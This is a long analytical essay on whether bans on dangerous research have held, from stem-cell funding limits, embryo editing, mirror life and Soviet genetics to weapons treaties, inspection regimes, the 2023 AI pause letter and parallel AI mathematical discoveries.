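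The policy called for guidance to institutions by mid-November 2026 and gave universities until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue the guidance and set up the review. A *Science* news report, published by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 suspended NIH projects. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some others study antibodies and use no pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects in the same report that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter controls but thinks agencies could apply this policy too loosely or too tightly.

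Both the order and the policy work mainly through federal money. Universities that take it must also report risky work they do with other funds, but the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar rules. The policy says that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

### What happens when the money goes

An American decision on stem cells shows how much research a funding limit prevents. Embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any kind of cell in the body, and scientists obtain human ones by destroying embryos a few days old. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to lines that already existed. (A line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory.) Research on new lines remained legal with other funding.

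*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to estimate the effect of the 2001 limits. Scientists usually cite the paper that reported a discovery they build on, so the number of papers citing a field's founding work is a rough measure of later research. A new field normally grows, so counting American papers before and after 2001 would not have been enough to show the policy's effect. The economists therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in American research on these cells after the policy with the change in research that the policy had not affected. They used the second change to estimate how American research would have changed without the limits.

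American output was 35 to 40% below the level expected from the comparison. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered while the limits were still in force. The ITIF (2012), a think tank, was therefore only partly right to cite this result as evidence that private money does not make up for lost public funding.

Furman and colleagues found that scientists at elite American institutions, and Americans working with partners abroad, were responsible for the recovery. These scientists could find other money. A Harvard group created 17 new cell lines with private support, and in 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. President Obama removed the main restriction in 2009. The study's estimate depends on how well the comparison fields match stem-cell research, and a count of papers does not show how important the missing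 ones would have been. But it makes sense that taking away public money slowed the work for a few years and moved it towards scientists with richer or foreign backers.

### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult sheep. Most scientists condemned the idea of cloning a human baby, and many governments soon outlawed it. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born. A company linked to a religious movement claimed such a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence.

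It is hard to tell how much the norm against human cloning has held scientists back. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often died early or had abnormalities. Few parents want a copy of themselves enough to accept such risks, and no government or large company needs human clones. Campaigners who hope for a similar taboo on AI research would be asking people to give up something far more useful.

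Heritable gene editing is a harder case because more people might want it. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child and that child's descendants carry the change. Parents could use it to avoid passing on a serious disease, although many can already do so by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos that nobody would implant.

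In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls did not need the edits, since doctors already had safer ways to keep their HIV-positive father from infecting them. The edits also did not exactly copy the natural mutation that protects some people. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that his group had forged ethical approval documents, and it gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

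The punishment probably discouraged others, but it came after the children were born. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. The norm relied on colleagues to notice and report breaches, and these scientists had no obvious place to report one. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

Since late 2015 the US Congress has used spending bills, much as it did with the Dickey Amendment, to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials that would produce a gene-edited child. No trial can legally start without the agency's review. In 2025 the American start-ups Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio were still openly working towards embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said that they would first study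 whether the technique could be safe. That year three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium on using embryo editing to create children. The start-ups' investors could profit if the rules change, and the companies could move to a country with weaker rules.

### A warning before the discovery

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

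In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them. If it found enough usable food, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it. The signatories included researchers who had worked towards mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her project.

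They wrote before anyone could make the organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that making one may become possible in ten to thirty years. The request is easier to accept this early, because no company sells a product based on mirror bacteria and few scientists would lose a career by leaving them alone. In June 2025 researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks, and the same year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 forbids federal funding for making mirror organisms, but no country has yet passed a law against the work.

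Scientists have not agreed on how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says that nearly everyone agrees about mirror life itself. But mirror versions of single molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down more slowly. Chemists would like a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, to make large mirror molecules cheaply, but a mirror bacterium would need one too. A ban on the finished organism leaves most of the useful chemistry alone but lets people come very close to making it. Banning the ribosome would leave a wider margin, but it would forbid research whose value is clearer than its danger. Scientists' restraint will be tested most if somebody finds a profitable use for the last steps towards a mirror organism.

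### The six-month AI pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

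No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as agreement with the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next major model. Musk launched xAI in July. The letter attracted a great deal of attention, and governments discussed the dangers of AI much more that year. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to this, because other things happened in the same months, including the rapid spread of ChatGPT.

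A pause might have been easy to arrange, because perhaps ten organisations in the world could have trained a model like GPT-4 in 2023. That is probably fewer than the number of laboratories that observed the pause on recombinant DNA. But the leaders of the three most prominent ones, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign the 2023 open letter. Most of the people who did sign were asking others to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues had offered in 1974 to give up their own experiments.

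The leading laboratories were also privately funded, by investors and by large companies with other businesses. Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI two months earlier. A government could not have stopped the laboratories by withholding grants, as American governments did with research on stem cells and viruses. Their backers were paying for models that could earn money soon, so a six-month pause would have been expensive even if everyone had joined it.

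A company that stopped alone could also have lost customers, staff and its next round of investment. The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, which would have reduced this risk, but nobody had a way to check what a rival was training. Some opponents of the pause pointed out that Chinese laboratories might not stop.

Finally, the laboratories had no agreed threshold to stay below. A biologist could tell from the description of an experiment whether it belonged to one of the two types in Berg's letter. "More powerful than GPT-4" was much vaguer, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used to train the model. Many people who worried about AI still thought that a model somewhat better than GPT-4 would be harmless, and the models that followed did not cause a catastrophe. The signatories could reply that they were asking for time because nobody could say where the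 danger began. Nobody could say that in 1974 either, but Berg's group had named particular experiments and a plausible way for each to cause harm.

The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

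## Have bans by states held?

Governments can stop research using police, courts and control over who gets a job, none of which Berg's biologists had. These work best inside a government's borders. A government that wants to stop work in a rival country first has to find out what the scientists there are doing, and it can't dismiss them.

### Soviet genetics

In the 1920s the Soviet Union was one of the best places to study heredity. Nikolai Vavilov, its leading plant geneticist, collected seeds in about 50 countries, and foreign geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. At the end of the decade Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms. Agriculture fell into crisis, and officials demanded quick results from scientists. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, promised new crop varieties in two or three years, when geneticists were promising them in four or five.

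Lysenko's best-known technique was to chill the seeds of winter crops and sow them in spring. He believed the treatment changed a plant's heredity, which geneticists already knew to be false. By 1935 the technique had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, and he blamed enemies for its failure. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that the authorities shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Yet universities still taught genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko in public until 1948.

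In August of that year, the academy held a week-long meeting for about 700 people. Stalin had gone over Lysenko's speech beforehand. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so anyone who still disagreed was defying the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The last, Joseph Rapoport, refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

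Officials then enforced the ban mainly by removing people from their posts. Two days after the meeting, the party began replacing the heads of the main colleges. On 23 August the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. The universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their posts or their rank. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists had bred for experiments. A geneticist who lost her strains would have had to start again, even if she had kept her notes.

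The state could do all this easily because it employed almost every biologist and controlled every university and publisher. It had more trouble with people who pretended to comply. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the meeting that he had followed Lysenko's approach. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed the doctrine but called the affair "sad and shameful" in his diary. In return, he was allowed to purge the Academy's institutes himself, and they lost fewer people than the universities did.

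The party also planned a meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but called it off because nuclear research had military value. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's power over biology. Within two years some physics institutes had set up genetics laboratories. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, supported Lysenko until the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Genetics then returned to the curriculum.

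The ban lasted sixteen years. Some other communist governments, including Bulgaria's and China's, copied it, but biologists in East Germany mostly ignored it. Genetics continued elsewhere. Geneticists from many countries had met in Stockholm a month before the Moscow meeting, and in 1953 researchers in Britain worked out the structure of DNA. Borinskaya and colleagues believe that Russian biology still suffers because several generations learned the subject from Lysenko's followers. They don't quantify the loss, and the effect of the ban would be hard to separate from that of the executions and the war.

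### The index of forbidden books

Economists have measured the effect of an older ban, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books. Pope Paul IV issued the first long Roman list in 1559, and the Church published the last edition in 1948. Catholics who read or kept a listed book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. The list included the works of Copernicus, Galileo and a serving member of the committee that compiled it.

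Italian scholarship declined over the following two centuries, but wars, plagues and lost trade could also explain this. To estimate the share due to censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected data on nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They checked which scholars appeared on the list and, as a measure of quality, counted every edition of each scholar's work in modern library catalogues. The median number of publications fell from 93 for Italian scholars active between 1470 and 1539 to 27 for those active between 1680 and 1749. Over the same period, the British median rose from 77 to 137.

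At first, the Church mostly censored the best scholars. In the 1470–1539 group, whose books it banned later, the median censored author had about thirteen times as many publications as the median scholar. By the last period the ratio was about six. The share of scholars with a banned work also fell, from 11% to 5%. Either the Church became more lenient or talented people moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a competent mathematician in Rome, gave up mathematics for Church law and became an authority on it.

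Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model to separate the effects. Each generation of authors reads the books of the one before, keeps the best ideas and adds new ones. Some books are acceptable to the Church and others are "revolutionary", and printers choose which kind to produce by comparing their quality and price. If *m* is the revolutionary share in one generation and censors remove a fraction β of those books, the share in the next generation is

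*m*′ = (1 − β)*m*² / [(1 − β)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²]

The shares are squared because a more common kind of book has more good ideas behind it and also reaches more of the next generation's readers, so an advantage grows. Without censorship, revolutionary books eventually take over if their share starts above one half and die out if it starts below. Censorship raises this threshold to 1/(2 − β).

The model fits the Italian data best if censors removed 18% of revolutionary books, which puts the threshold at about 55%. The revolutionary share was an estimated 52% before censorship, so it had been growing, but censorship that missed most revolutionary books was enough to reverse the trend. The share fell to 29% by the last period, whereas it rises to 62% in the model without censorship.

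Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. That is an increase of 1.82 in the natural log, or roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the loss came from people choosing safer work and half from readers being unable to get books. If Italian incomes had stayed level instead of falling by about 20%, the average log would have been only 12% higher.

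A count of library holdings is a crude measure of scholarship, and the model attributes to censorship any part of the decline that its other variables don't explain. It accounts for falling incomes but not directly for plague or war. With censorship set to zero and a lower starting point, the model roughly reproduces the British figures, which weren't used to fit it, and this gives it some support. I trust the direction of the result more than the exact 43%.

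### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Some disarmament campaigners see Japan as a more hopeful precedent. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The local lord bought two and had a swordsmith copy them. Japanese armies used guns heavily in the civil wars that followed. In 1603 the Tokugawa family established a military government, the shogunate, which kept the country mostly at peace for two and a half centuries.

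In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years and went back to swords. He thought this proved that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that an episode in a peaceful, feudal and closed country could prove so much.

Historians of Japan have since disputed the episode itself. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings, largely from local records. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving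 rebels, but his successor gave them back almost at once.

Farmers needed the guns to keep boar and deer off their crops, but the authorities were fairly successful at stopping people from shooting at each other. A decree of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Villagers registered their guns with their domain, and each village decided who could be trusted with one. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and during protests peasants fired guns only as signals.

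Part of Perrin's account may still be right. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the researcher Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended innovation in firearms. Others think that gunsmiths had little reason to improve a weapon nobody was using in war. Either way, Japan could safely let its guns become outdated only while no foreign power threatened it. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and several domains hurried to buy modern weapons.

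### Counting nuclear material

Rival governments that agree to a ban need some assurance that the others are keeping it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has the most developed system for this. It took effect in 1970. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised never to acquire them. The treaty restricts building weapons, and its inspectors mostly leave research alone, so members may still study nuclear physics and run power stations.

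A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the type used in bombs, and enrichment raises that to around 90% for a typical weapon. The machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to track the material itself.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, does this much as an auditor checks a warehouse. A government declares all its nuclear material, and each plant records what comes in and goes out. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find:

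material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the amount of material unaccounted for is zero. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within three months if it is still in used reactor fuel.

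Measurement error matters at a large plant. If a factory extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and more frequent checks. Accounting works much better at an ordinary power station, where they can count whole fuel assemblies.

### Iraq's secret programme

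Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s, inspectors usually visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors, and they found all of it there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same site. In practice, inspectors went only to the places Iraq had declared.

The scientists mainly used calutrons, machines with large electromagnets that the Manhattan Project had used during the Second World War. Western countries had long since abandoned calutrons as inefficient and published much of the design, so few analysts were looking for them. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders also ordered a crash programme to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting. They hoped to finish between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

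After Iraq lost the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In September another team found documents about the weapons programme, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The programme had employed thousands of people for most of a decade without the IAEA finding it.

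The IAEA's governing board responded by confirming that it could demand access to sites that states had not declared. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the dust to laboratories, where a few particles can show how far a state has enriched uranium. In 1992 they used such methods in North Korea and found that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them into two suspect sites. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

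Since 1997 governments have been able to volunteer for a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires them to report uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

Iran's case shows how much a ban depends on inspectors' access. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. A deal in 2015 limited the country's uranium and centrifuges (spinning machines for enrichment) and gave inspectors wide access. Breakout time is the time a party needs to reach the forbidden result once it decides to break an agreement. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits and reduced the inspectors'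 access.

Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors have never seen another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. The last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. At up to 60% enrichment, that amount contains as much as 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which by the IAEA's measure would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much of this uranium there is or where it is.

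### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

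The treaty deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only country to have joined and then built a bomb. But governments that badly wanted a bomb had a reason not to join. Forecasters in the 1960s also tended to count countries that could build a bomb, many of which never decided to. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The treaty probably helped most with undecided governments, because inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs either.

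Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now have trouble agreeing on anything further. The treaty has 191 parties, which review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). This year's conference ended on 22 May without agreement, even though the final draft was only eight pages long, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran and the United States were among the countries in dispute. It was the third conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026). The treaty remains in force, and inspections don't depend on these conferences. The next one is in 2031, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) warns that governments may find it harder to justify the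 effort if conditions get worse before then.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

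The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that a single factory in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency.

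In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in the city until 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the suspected leak. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

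By then the programme was no longer secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described it to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The programme had continued for more than fifteen years after the convention took effect. American and British officials visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

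Because nobody could check, honest governments could not prove that they had no biological weapons programs. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek said he believed it was lying until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991.

Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Members set up a new working group in 2022, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance. The convention still has no inspectors in 2026. The US State Department reported in 2024 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

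### Chemical weapons and the unused inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger rules. Members declare their weapons and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical factories. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its stock, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated as much of an entire class of weapons under inspection.

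The convention provides challenge inspections to look for undeclared weapons, but no government has ever requested one. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours.

Governments have had grounds to demand inspections. In 2018, less than a year after Russia had supposedly destroyed all its chemical weapons, somebody used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. The British government blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory. A lethal amount fits in a perfume bottle and the Russians would have had days to move it, so inspectors might have found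 nothing, which would have helped Russia. An accuser may also have to reveal how it knows where to look, and could face a demand for an inspection in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Victims, shell fragments and soil samples had shown them that Syria still had weapons and that its declaration was incomplete. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

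### How violators were caught

To make nuclear material in secret, a government needs uranium, specialised equipment and usually a large plant. Enrichment also leaves particles that are very hard to clean up. A biological weapons programme can start from a few cells and grow them in the same tanks that a vaccine factory uses. Inspectors who found anthrax in such a factory would still have to decide what it was for. They would not have had to decide this about Iraq's calutrons, because Iraq had promised to declare any uranium enrichment, whatever its purpose.

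Even in the nuclear case, inspectors rarely found a secret site without help. Exiles pointed to Natanz, and an Iraqi defector described the calutrons in 1991. Inspectors can check a tip by going to the building and taking samples, which a spy agency cannot do. Before 1991, inspectors were in Iraq but had nobody to tell them which buildings to inspect. Pasechnik told the British where to look in the Soviet Union, but no treaty gave anyone the right to go there. A secret programme that employs thousands of people has many who could reveal it, but the Soviet one ran for years before a senior insider did.

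Governments can also wrongly believe that a country is breaking a ban. Saddam Hussein had ended Iraq's nuclear programme and destroyed most of his chemical and biological weapons by the mid-1990s, but he obstructed inspectors and kept poor records of the destruction, so many governments concluded that he was still hiding weapons. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and, after more than three months, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway in March 2003.

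## Is every possible technology bound to be built?

Genetics research continued elsewhere despite the Soviet ban, and Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret failed because one team in Paris published its results. Many people conclude from cases like these that every possible technology will eventually be built, even if it is banned.

The argument that every possible technology will be built relies on three observations. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, so stopping one of them may only change who gets the credit. When most competitors hold back, anyone who carries on can expect a bigger reward. And a ban works only if every group keeps to it.

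AI companies feel the second of these pressures. In a 2026 statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, backers including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, though they also want the option to buy time.

A simple calculation illustrates the third observation. Suppose *n* groups are able to make a discovery, and each has a chance *p* of going ahead in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody goes ahead in *T* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. If *p* is 1% and *T* is ten years, that chance is 74% for three groups, 37% for ten, and 0.004% for a hundred. The group that goes ahead doesn't have to be reckless. In 2016, Bostrom and two colleagues described a "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning groups each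 estimate whether a step would do good, and the one that overestimates the benefit most takes it. But the formula assumes that the groups decide independently, and a frightening accident or a credible threat of prison would lower *p* for all of them at once.

### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the parts for it, as the steamboat did once people had boats and steam engines.

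The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries and reported in 1961 that 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, and 17 involved five to nine. He believed that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. He pointed out that many scientists credited with a sole discovery had rivals who dropped the work when they read the winner's paper, so any count of multiple discoveries is probably too low.

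In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce numbers close to Merton's. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 184 apples are grabbed by two men, 61 by three and 15 by four. The match is weaker for five or more men, where the model predicts only about four apples. It also leaves 368 apples untouched, so frequent multiple discovery doesn't show that scientists find everything within reach at any one time. If the men keep coming back, though, fewer than ten of the original apples should be left after five rounds. The model therefore suggests that a discovery might be delayed but is unlikely to be prevented permanently.

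The delay varies widely. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn, another historian of science, argued that the dozen people who share the credit for the conservation of energy had said rather different things, which only looked identical later. None of these lists shows that people always use what they discover, and many more countries could build a nuclear weapon than have done so.

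### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom made the most careful version of the inevitability argument in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

People often quote the conjecture without its condition, and the rest of it is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom sets no date, so a halt of two hundred years would be consistent with it. He writes about capabilities, and there may be several ways to reach one, so a particular dangerous design might never be built. He also says the conjecture could be false if some capability is too difficult ever to reach, or if people go on developing other technologies but never develop one that they could have had. A lasting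 halt to AI would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that such a halt is impossible, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that the halt won't happen.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, two AI companies reached the same mathematical result, within days of each other, about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no method could avoid this exponential growth. For some fixed number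 *c* above zero, every method would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles.

OpenAI's model proved this false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that its method takes a number of steps whose exponent grows roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* increases, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*.

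OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, and the company announced the result on the 26th. Anthropic posted its own refutation on the 27th. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core method on 16 October with no human input, and OpenAI's model had worked "independently and concurrently". Anthropic is the only source for the 16 October date. If its account is right, it did not copy the method from OpenAI's announcement, although the announcement may well have led it to publish sooner.

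Even without copying, the two discoveries may have had much in common. Both models learned from much the same published mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI had also released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, some of them in theoretical computer science. Those papers could have given a rival useful techniques, or at least shown which problems were worth trying, but Anthropic's account of its discovery doesn't mention them.

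A similar question had come up that summer, when a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California proved the same result using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that this raised doubts about what counts as independent discovery. To prevent two truly independent discoveries of the same result, the authorities would have to stop both groups, but if both discoveries came from one model, withdrawing it might be enough.

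The October case is good evidence that leading laboratories with similar tools can arrive at the same idea almost together. It also shows how little computation the last step can take. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens, or word fragments, to find the method. Even at a high estimate of 10¹³ FLOP per token, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. This figure excludes the model's own training and any failed attempts. The question had stayed open for 27 years without such models. Once people knew the answer, at least two researchers wrote simpler proofs within days.

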